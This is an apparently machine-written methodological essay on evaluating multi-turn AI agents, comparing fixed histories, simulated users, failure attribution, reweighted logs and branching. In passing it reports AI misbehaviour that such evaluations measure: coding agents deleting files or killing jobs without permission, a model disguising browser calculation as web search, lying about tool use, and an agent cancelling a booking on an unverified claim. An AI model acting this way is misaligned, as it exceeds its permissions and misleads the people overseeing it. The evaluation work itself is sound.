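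The study reports no control that keeps the original reply and regenerates the turns after it, so it's unclear how much of the 63.7% is due to chance. Chance may also inflate the average gain from replacing one reply, 0.148, because the conversations chosen from pass-or-fail tasks had all failed, so their scores could only rise or stay the same. The result for all 2,973 conversations doesn't have this problem because the researchers didn't select them for failure.

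The researchers replayed the recorded user messages, so the results show how the agent's earlier replies affect its later ones through its own context, but not how they do so by changing what the user says.

The researchers also looked for signs of harmful replies in the internal state of one model, Qwen3-14B. Replacing a reply changed that state more when the replacement helped than when it made no difference. But no single sign worked across all the tasks they tested, so for now the reruns are still needed to identify harmful replies.

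### Was the task too hard, or the conversation?

An agent may fail because the task is too hard for it, in which case searching for a bad turn is pointless. *TurnFlow* tests for this by taking each conversation that an agent consistently failed, putting all the user's facts, constraints and the final request into one prompt, and giving that prompt to the same agent. As a control, it does the same with conversations that the agent consistently passed.

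| What the scenario tests | Failed conversations that passed as one prompt | Passed conversations that still passed as one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping up with changing constraints | 81.2% | 91.0% |
| Combining constraints from different turns | 78.1% | 92.0% |
| Putting a firm rule before a preference | 54.7% | 73.0% |
| Noticing that a plan has outgrown the user's means | 34.4% | 55.0% |
| Going back to an unresolved decision | 1.6% | 13.6% |

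There were 64 failed conversations of each kind, 320 in total, and half of the 320 passed when the task was given as a single prompt. For the first two kinds, the agents could usually do the task, but having to do it through a conversation made them fail.

The last two rows are harder to interpret. Failing the single prompt is good evidence that the task itself was too hard only if the control cases, which agents had passed as conversations, mostly pass as single prompts too. Only one of the 64 failures about an unresolved decision and three of the 22 control cases passed as one prompt, so the conversation must have helped in some of the other control cases. In one *TurnFlow* example, a new graduate wants to sign up eight clients as a freelancer, and the agent warns that the plan has serious problems. When the graduate later gets ready to pitch to the first shop, the agent passes by returning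 to its own warning, which a single prompt would not contain.

Passing the single prompt doesn't show which turn caused the failure either. The agent's own replies may have misled it, or it may have had trouble combining facts from separate messages. Replacing its replies with placeholders helps distinguish these explanations, because the facts still arrive in separate messages.

### Can people and models find the cause by reading?

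Reruns are expensive, so developers usually read the transcript themselves or have a language model read it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When dataset to test how well models do this. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts read the transcripts, without rerunning anything, and marked the earliest step whose correction they judged would have turned the failure into a success. This took 84 hours, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

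GPT-4o's best average accuracy was 53.5% at identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% at identifying the exact step. Choosing a step at random would have scored about 11.6%. Later systems do better. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, put the best published step accuracies at 52% on the part of the dataset with short runs and 28% on the part with longer ones.

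A method can have high accuracy without identifying what caused a failure. Naagarajan and Streif labelled failures in τ-bench and found that always choosing the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of runs. They reran the database actions to look for a decisive step, meaning a change after which the agent could no longer reach the correct outcome, like the keyboard exchange in Rossi's case. Only 66 of 596 failures had one. In the others, the agent had stopped or handed over to a human, and they labelled that point by convention.

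When Naagarajan and Streif explained this convention to a judge model, the model's accuracy on one set rose from 41% to 85%, so much of its error had come from using a different definition of "decisive". The 596 failures came from Llama 3.1-8B, an old and small model. The share of failures with a decisive step varies a lot, and was 87% for GPT-4.1 on the phone tasks of τ²-Bench.

Many failures also contain more than one error. Naagarajan and Streif report that 81% of 143 runs in TRAIL, another dataset with marked errors, have several, with an average of four. MAST, a scheme for classifying failures in systems with several agents, sorts failures into 14 types but doesn't identify where they occurred. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that one type, poor verification, is also frequent in successful runs, so finding it in a failed run doesn't show that it caused the failure.

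Researchers can be surer of the cause if they plant the error themselves. Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures, each made by inserting one error into a successful run (*ReCast*, 2026). But planted errors may differ from natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examines AFTraj, a dataset with both kinds. A simple classifier that read one turn at a time beat GPT-4.1 on planted errors but lost to it on natural ones.

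Shen and colleagues compared judges' answers with the drops they had measured in a coding agent's chance of success. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3 each read 47 of the agent's failed runs and named the first mistake. They picked the step with the largest drop in only seven of their 188 answers. At 66% of the steps they named, the agent's chance of success didn't fall at all. A human annotator also read some of the runs, and there was no drop at five of the ten steps tested. The two GPT-6 models even found mistakes in eight of ten successful runs.

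Seven out of 188 understates the judges' accuracy, because the measured step is itself uncertain. Shen and colleagues used about 330 reruns per failure, some of them only to test the judges' answers. In simulations, the procedure without those test reruns identified the exact step 28% of the time. In 30 of the 47 failures, no single step accounted for half of the loss, so there was no good answer to which step caused the failure. Estimates of the point of no return were more reliable. The failures came from coding runs without a user, and conversations may be different.

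Canale and Soulis report better results with a different question. They gave 13 models the transcripts of 62 failed runs from a simulated shop's back office and asked each model to choose one step and one replacement action. Grok 4.7's choices raised the success rate the most, by 51 points more than the placebo did, and Claude Haiku 5.5's raised it the least, by 32 points more. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

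In one of these runs, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Nine models rewrote the email, and with each rewrite the agent succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one of five with the original. Two models instead went back nine steps and had the agent look up an order, which led to three successes out of five, compared with none for the placebo. Another model changed a refund amount, and all five continuations failed, although three of five had succeeded with the original amount. The run could be saved in at least two places, so a benchmark that accepts only one step as correct would have marked one of them wrong.

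The two studies are compatible. Canale and Soulis gave credit for any repair that worked, while Shen and colleagues looked for the step where the agent's chance of success fell. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent repeated in most fresh attempts. Many of these were probably habits, which a better action can fix even if the agent's chance of success never dropped at that step. A model's reading of a transcript is therefore a good source of repairs to test, but weak evidence about which turn caused the failure.

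### How to investigate one failed conversation

An evaluator can combine these methods as follows:

1. Check the test before the agent. Compare the simulator's messages with its brief, and check the answer key and tool results. In an audit of 100 *TurnFlow* scenarios, people found only 87 sound in every respect. If the simulator withheld a fact that the agent had asked for, fix the simulator and run the scenario again.
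2. Check that a restored conversation behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a test environment with random tool failures. When 20% of tool calls failed, 20 of the 24 continued differently from the live run, because the software hadn't saved its position in the sequence of random numbers. The restored copies all agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would have hidden the problem.
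3. Run the scenario eight times from the start and eight times as a single prompt. This gives a rough idea of whether the agent can do the task and how often the conversation gets in the way.
4. Restart the conversation before each of the agent's replies, eight times each, with the simulator responding to whatever the agent now says. Add reruns on both sides of the largest drop until there are 32 on each.
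5. Choose one or two suspicious replies, using the drops and a model's reading of the transcript. Write a better version of each and compare it with the original, with 32 reruns for both. If the original reply changed the database, undo that change as well, or the agent will see a corrected conversation and uncorrected data.

For a conversation of five exchanges, steps 4 and 5 take about 150 reruns if there is only one suspicious reply. That is too many for every failure but affordable for one that keeps coming back or could do serious harm. The results then point to a likely cause:

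| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The simulator broke its brief, or the answer key is wrong | The test |
| The agent fails from the start and as a single prompt, though similar control cases pass | The task is too hard for the agent |
| It passes as a single prompt but not in conversation, even with placeholders for its earlier replies | Trouble combining facts from several messages |
| Its chance of success drops sharply at one reply | A slip in that reply |
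| There is no drop at a reply, but a better version saves the conversation | A habit |
| Its chance of success drops at a user message | The simulator's choice of words or facts, or the agent's failure to ask for more |
| Its chance of success declines over several turns | No single turn |

A user message can seem to cause a failure that actually comes from the agent's habit, as with the agent that always files at once, so the evaluator should test a better reply to that message before blaming the simulator. If the better reply works with the live simulator but not with the recorded user messages, it probably helped by changing what the user said next.

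## When is a fixed history the better test?

A fixed history is the right tool when an evaluator restores a failed conversation to see what the agent would say next. The score measures how good the agent's next reply is after particular histories. Context bias is an error only when someone uses that score to answer a different question, such as how well the agent handles conversations, which depends on the histories the agent produces itself.

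Let $d_*(h)$ be how often each history occurs in the situation the evaluator cares about. A benchmark with histories from source $b$ then has the error

$$\sum_h \big[d_b(h) - d_*(h)\big]\, q(\pi, h).$$

When the question is how well the agent handles conversations, $d_*$ is the agent's own distribution $d_\pi$, and the error is the context bias. When the question is how well it writes the next reply, $d_*$ is $d_b$, so the error is zero no matter who wrote the assistant turns. The history then doesn't bias the score, though the judge can still be wrong.

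### What live conversations can't offer

With a fixed history, a reader can compare two agents' replies to the same message and judge which is better. The items also stay the same, so later models can take the same test. A simulated user, by contrast, is usually a language model, and once its provider withdraws it, nobody can repeat the test exactly.

Logged histories also contain messages from real people with their own goals. Each message fits the reply before it, and evaluators don't have to show that a simulated user behaves like a person.

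The strongest argument for fixed histories is that they let evaluators test situations an agent rarely reaches. If a situation arises in one of every 2,000 conversations, an evaluator needs about 100,000 live conversations to see it 50 times, but only 50 prepared histories. Some of these situations are also too dangerous to wait for. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) includes such a test. According to *Claude Code*, a page in an online guide to the card, the evaluators took real coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files or killing jobs without permission. They cut each session off just before that action and had the tested models continue. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, another page of the guide, reports that Mythos Preview was less destructive than Claude Opus 4.6.

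A fixed history that puts an agent in a risky situation can test what the agent does next, but not how often it would get into that situation on its own. Suppose agent A comes close to deleting files in 1% of its sessions and deletes them in 20% of those, while agent B comes close in 5% and deletes them in 10% of those. The fixed-history test makes B look twice as safe, but in use B deletes files in 0.5% of sessions and A in 0.2%.

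The choice of histories can also bias the comparison. For one test of made-up answers, Anthropic selected prompts on which Opus 4.6 tended to invent things. According to the card, this raises Opus 4.6's rate of made-up answers relative to the other models. The destructiveness test would have the same bias if most of its sessions came from one of the models being compared.

### Comparing models on the same real conversations

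Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) chose a fixed history for *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* because they study single replies. Their benchmark, PersTurnBench, estimates how satisfied a particular person would be with a reply at a particular point in a conversation. It uses 300 turns from 90 people's Chinese-language conversations about planning recipes, gifts or trips, or learning a skill. Each model receives the real conversation up to a user message and writes one reply, which is not included in the history for later turns.

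The original users rated the assistant's replies from 1 to 5, but they never saw the new ones, so a language model has to predict their ratings. For each user, the model first reads how that person rated replies in other kinds of task and notes, for example, what separated a 3 from a 4. It then scores the new replies, and a program adjusts the scores to match that person's usual spread of ratings.

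Seven models fell into rough groups. Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did best. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came next with overlapping margins of error, and MiniMax M2.7 was clearly last.

The judge is the weak point of this ranking. On 6,474 replies with real ratings, its predictions correlated with those ratings at only 0.36. That is better than the 0.21 of the best judge given no information about the user, but the judge could still easily score a style higher than the users would. A stronger judge model reached 0.42 on a sample of 20 users. Wang, Guo and colleagues describe the benchmark as a way to screen models before a study with people. Asking some of the original users to rate the new replies to their own messages would be a direct check.

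### When another author's history is the real condition

Sometimes an agent must continue a conversation it didn't begin. A support worker may hand a customer over to a chatbot, or a company may switch models partway through. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on another Anthropic system card, describes a switch to Opus 4.8, visible to the user, when safety classifiers flag a request to Claude Fable 5. In that situation, Opus 4.8 normally continues from a history written by Fable 5, so testing it on its own history would bias the results.

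Even an agent's ability to recognize inserted turns is much less of a problem here. If Opus 4.8 behaves differently because the earlier replies don't sound like its own, it will do so with users too, and the score should include that effect.

The histories still have to resemble the conversations that are handed over. Conversations that trigger a safety classifier are unusual, so a random sample of Fable 5's conversations would be a poor test of how Opus 4.8 takes over. A fixed history also matches real use only for Opus 4.8's first reply. After that, the history includes Opus 4.8's own words, so an evaluator who wants to test later replies should start from a real handover and continue the conversation with a simulated user or a person.

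### Regenerating the last reply in logged conversations

The largest test of how well fixed histories predict a model's behaviour in later use comes from OpenAI. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how the company estimates a new model's misbehaviour before release. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, cuts each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model checks that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about using a tool. After the release, OpenAI runs the same checks on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

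The researchers made these forecasts for several models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations with identifying details removed. Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind, meaning that the researchers finalized them after the model's release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

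The company's usual test also uses real prompts, but only difficult ones that had made earlier models misbehave. The researchers compared the two methods on categories of forbidden content whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Regenerated replies predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. Three of the six misses with the difficult prompts were ties, in which no model had produced any extremist content. Both methods test a single reply to a given prompt, so the result suggests that an ordinary sample of histories predicts ordinary use better than a sample chosen because it caused past failures.

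A much simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, regenerated replies came closer to the real rate than this forecast did in 11 of 20 categories, and a preregistered test showed no overall advantage ($p = 0.66$). Regenerated replies did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But that subset favours them, because a forecast of no change is certain to be wrong there. Nobody knows before the release which categories will change.

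The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while appearing to search the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. To find the cause of such errors, they also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations. Because these histories were the model's own, any difference from the real rate had to come from the testing software. They then compared these results with GPT-5.4's results on GPT-5.2's histories to see the effect of the histories.

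The software caused most of the largest errors. With perfect software, the worst remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. This figure comes closest to measuring context bias in real use, though it also includes changes in what users asked for. It is encouraging for this method, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, and an unrelated model's histories might differ more. The test measures how often single replies go wrong, so it can't show whether a whole conversation would fail. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts in early experiments.

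Models also rarely classify real histories as tests. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the regenerated ones as tests, compared with 99% or more for the traditional evaluations.

A coding agent needs more than the text of the conversation, because its next command may depend on files and websites as they were at the time. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. For about 120,000 internal coding sessions, Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the results of the agent's commands. When the simulator had no help, a model asked to tell a real continuation from a simulated one chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. The error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the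 code as it was at the time, a database of past commands and results, and read-only access to network services.

According to OpenAI, the method can't reliably detect failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, so evaluators still need histories written or chosen to provoke such failures.

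Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Within each category of misbehaviour, the rankings of five OpenAI models by their WildChat rates and by their real rates had an average correlation of 0.57. Forecast errors were about 37 times as large for misbehaviour connected with tools and long tasks as for the other categories. About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, so they contain little of what makes such tasks go wrong.

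### Reweighting conversations that already happened

Logs also record how each conversation ended. Off-policy evaluation uses these outcomes to estimate how well a new agent would have done, without running it. The idea is to give more weight to logged conversations that the new agent would have been more likely to produce. If agent $\pi_b$ held the conversation and $\pi$ is the new agent, the importance weight is

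$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(r_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_b(r_t \mid h_t)}.$$

The probabilities of the user's messages cancel out of the formula, because a user who has seen the same conversation will respond in the same way whichever agent wrote it. The estimate of the new agent's success rate is the average of $w_i Y_i$ over the logged conversations, where $Y_i$ is 1 for a success. It is unbiased as long as the old agent had some chance of writing any message the new one might write.

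In the earlier shop example, the old assistant recommended the good item half the time, and 80% of those customers bought it. A new assistant that always recommends it has a ratio of $1/0.5 = 2$ for those conversations and 0 for the rest. The estimated purchase rate is $0.5 \times 2 \times 0.8 = 80\%$, which is correct, while the simulator trained on outcome labels gave 50%.

Suppose a conversation contains ten such choices. A ratio of 2 per turn becomes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Only one logged conversation in 1,024 contains all ten of the new agent's choices. It gets a weight of 1,024 and the rest get zero, so about ten of 10,000 logged conversations contribute to the estimate. If the new agent's true success rate is 80%, the standard error of the estimate is about 29 percentage points. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of conversations reduces it to about 13 points. With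 10,000 live conversations, the standard error would be 0.4 points.

Evaluators can see this problem in their own data by calculating the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is about ten here. Smaller differences between the agents are less harmful. If each turn's ratio is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2, then after ten turns the effective sample is still about two thirds of the original. But the loss always grows geometrically with the number of turns, which researchers call the curse of horizon. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the same kind of growth affects user simulators trained on outcome labels when evaluators use them with a new agent.

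Free text makes the problem worse because each reply is a long series of choices. If the new agent's probability is 5% higher for each token of a 100-token reply, the ratio for that single reply is already about 131. Evaluators therefore usually apply the method to a few recorded decisions, such as whether the agent used a tool, rather than to its exact words.

### A model of the outcome, and a combination

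The alternative is to train a model on the logs to predict the outcome from the history and the reply. In *Iterative Policy Optimization*, Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained such a model on negotiations and used it to improve an agent. The model scores a possible reply by the negotiation's probable outcome, without simulating the remaining turns. An evaluator could score replies to fixed histories in the same way, to learn which reply helps the conversation most as well as which reads best.

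Using predictions avoids the problem of very large importance weights, but the predictions can be wrong, especially for replies unlike any in the logs. They also assume that the logged agent will write the rest of the conversation. Jiang and colleagues point out that judging one agent from another's conversations requires a correction.

Doubly robust estimators combine the two approaches. They start with the model's prediction and use the weights only to correct its errors. For a single decision,

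$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat q(h_i, \pi) + w_i\big(Y_i - \hat q(h_i, r_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $\hat q(h_i, r_i)$ is the predicted outcome of the logged reply and $\hat q(h_i, \pi)$ is the average prediction for the new agent's replies. If the model predicts that 70% of customers will buy the good item, the estimate starts at 70%. The logged customers who received that recommendation bought it 10 points more often than predicted, and the correction adds $0.5 \times 2 \times 10 = 10$ points, which gives 80%. The estimate is right on average if either the weights or the predictions are right. Over many turns, however, the corrections contain the same product of ratios, so a good model reduces the problem without removing it.

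Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, applied these methods to a health coach. Seven students had used the coach for several days and rated 280 of its replies. For each turn, the researchers considered which tool the coach used, if any, and whether it answered briefly or in detail. They estimated the old coach's probability of making each choice from the logs and capped the weights at 50. They then compared rules such as always using a tool and never using one.

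Always using a tool had the highest total score, 0.304, compared with 0.044 for never using one, but the margins of error overlap. It was slightly behind on both parts of the score, objective results and satisfaction, and led only in the total, which weights the two parts according to how much the user knows about health.

Ozolcer and Bae emphasize that the average hides harm to some users. Always using a tool lowered both objective results and satisfaction for people with little health knowledge but high confidence. This is a good reason to report results by group, but the study's seven students were split into four groups, with fewer than two people per group on average, so the finding may describe one person.

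The weights in this study cover only the two decisions in a single turn, which avoids the factor of 1,024, but the histories still come from the old coach. A coach that always used tools would have had different conversations by the tenth turn, so the estimate has context bias, like any other fixed-history score. Ozolcer and Bae therefore say they don't claim to estimate a rule's value over a long conversation.

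### Branching from conversations the agent began

Evaluators can save the state of a conversation the agent has started and continue it from that point in several ways. This keeps some of the efficiency of a fixed history while using a history the agent generated itself.

*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) introduces DIVERT, a system for finding failures in this way. DIVERT first runs a τ-bench task normally a few times and saves everything before each user message, including the database and the simulator's state. A language model then reads a finished conversation and picks the user message whose replacement would change the agent's behaviour most. The model writes three alternatives that keep the user's aim, and DIVERT selects the one least similar in meaning to the original. The conversation resumes from the saved state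 with the new message and runs to its end.

In one example, a customer wants to cancel a flight but has no proof of insurance, and the agent correctly refuses. In the branch, the customer supplies an insurance confirmation number. The agent cancels the booking, although the airline's records show no insurance.

Nakash and colleagues compared 12 complete conversations per task with eight complete ones plus four branches, using GPT-OSS-120B as the agent:

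| Method | Failures found per 100,000 agent tokens | Tasks with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 complete conversations | 13.6 | 78 |
| 8 complete, 4 branches with ordinary user messages | 15.1 | 75 |
| 8 complete, 4 branches with the full method | 16.2 | 81 |

More than half of the efficiency gain comes from not repeating the start of each conversation. Ordinary branches find failures in fewer tasks, though, because they stay close to existing conversations. The new user messages make up for this narrower coverage.

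On the airline tasks, branching used about 8% fewer tokens to expose failures in the same number of tasks. Two complete conversations and two branches per task exposed failures in 40 tasks with 658,000 tokens, while four complete conversations per task exposed failures in 40 tasks with 715,000. Branching would save more in tasks with a long, routine beginning.

DIVERT chooses both the moment and the message to cause difficulty, so the share of branches that fail does not estimate how often the agent fails with users. Some of the new messages may also depart from the user's brief. A language model judged that 25% of them missed the user's aim, compared with 28% of the simulator's original messages. To estimate the failure rate, an evaluator should choose the branching points at random and let the simulator continue as usual. When calculating the margin of error, the evaluator should treat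 branches from the same conversation as one cluster.

Branching doesn't give two agents the same test. If both continue from a state that agent A saved, agent B works from A's history instead of its own. This gives A the advantage that GPT-4.1 had when it supplied the histories in AMemGym.

### What each test costs

Suppose every user message has 50 tokens and every reply 300, with no tools or hidden reasoning. A fixed-history item ends on the tenth user message, and the agent writes one reply. In the simulated version, the agent writes all ten replies and a simulator with a 500-token brief writes every user message except the first, which comes with the scenario. In both cases, a judge reads the whole conversation and 300 tokens of instructions, then writes a 100-token verdict on the tenth reply.

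| | Fixed-history item | Simulated conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent calls | 1 | 10 |
| Simulator calls | 0 | 9 |
| Judge calls | 1 | 1 |
| Tokens read | 7,000 | 40,300 |
| Tokens written | 400 | 3,550 |

If a token costs five times as much to write as to read, and all the models have the same prices, the simulated conversation costs about 6.5 times as much as the fixed-history test. Discounts for text that a model has already processed would narrow the gap, and tool calls would widen it. Obtaining the fixed history also costs money, but only once.

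Testing with a fixed history takes fewer model calls, mostly because the agent produces one reply for scoring instead of ten. A benchmark such as MT-Bench-101, which tests the agent at every turn of a prepared dialogue, needs as many agent calls as a simulated conversation of the same length and avoids only the calls to the user simulator.

A cheaper test can be more accurate even if it is slightly biased. The budget for 200 simulated conversations would buy about 1,290 fixed-history items. For an agent whose tenth reply is right half the time, the standard error is 3.5 points with the conversations and 1.4 with the fixed histories. If the evaluator wants to know how the agent does in its own conversations, the fixed histories give a closer estimate on average as long as the context bias is below about 3.2 points. With ten times the budget, that limit falls to about one point. Fixed histories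 are therefore a reasonable way to narrow down a long list of agents cheaply, but they are poorly suited to choosing between the last two.

### Choosing a design

| The evaluator's question | Design | Main bias | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent writes the best next reply at these points? | Fixed histories from real users | Histories chosen because one agent failed on them, or a judge with the wrong preferences | Record how the histories were chosen, and have people rate some of the replies |
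| How often will a new model's replies misbehave in ordinary use? | Regenerated replies in recent logs | Test software that differs from real use, and outdated histories | Regenerate the current model's replies in its own logs and compare the rates |
| How well does an agent take over from another agent or a person? | Histories from real handovers, then live conversation | Histories from the wrong source or the wrong moment | Compare them with a sample of actual handovers |
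| What does an agent do in a rare or dangerous state? | Histories cut off just before the critical action | The score omits how often the agent gets there | Estimate that rate from the agent's own conversations |
| Would a different rule for one decision have worked better? | Reweighted logs | A few conversations with huge weights, or histories from the old rule | Report the effective sample size, then try the rule with a few users |
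| Does an agent hold out against a fixed sequence of demands? | Scripted user | Messages that don't fit the agent's replies | Count the misfits for each agent |
| In what ways can this agent fail? | Branches from its own saved conversations | Branches chosen to cause failure | Check the new messages against the brief, and take failure rates from unbranched runs |
| Which agent handles whole conversations better? | Interactive evaluation with a simulator | A simulator that suits one agent better | Hold conversations between people and the leading agents |
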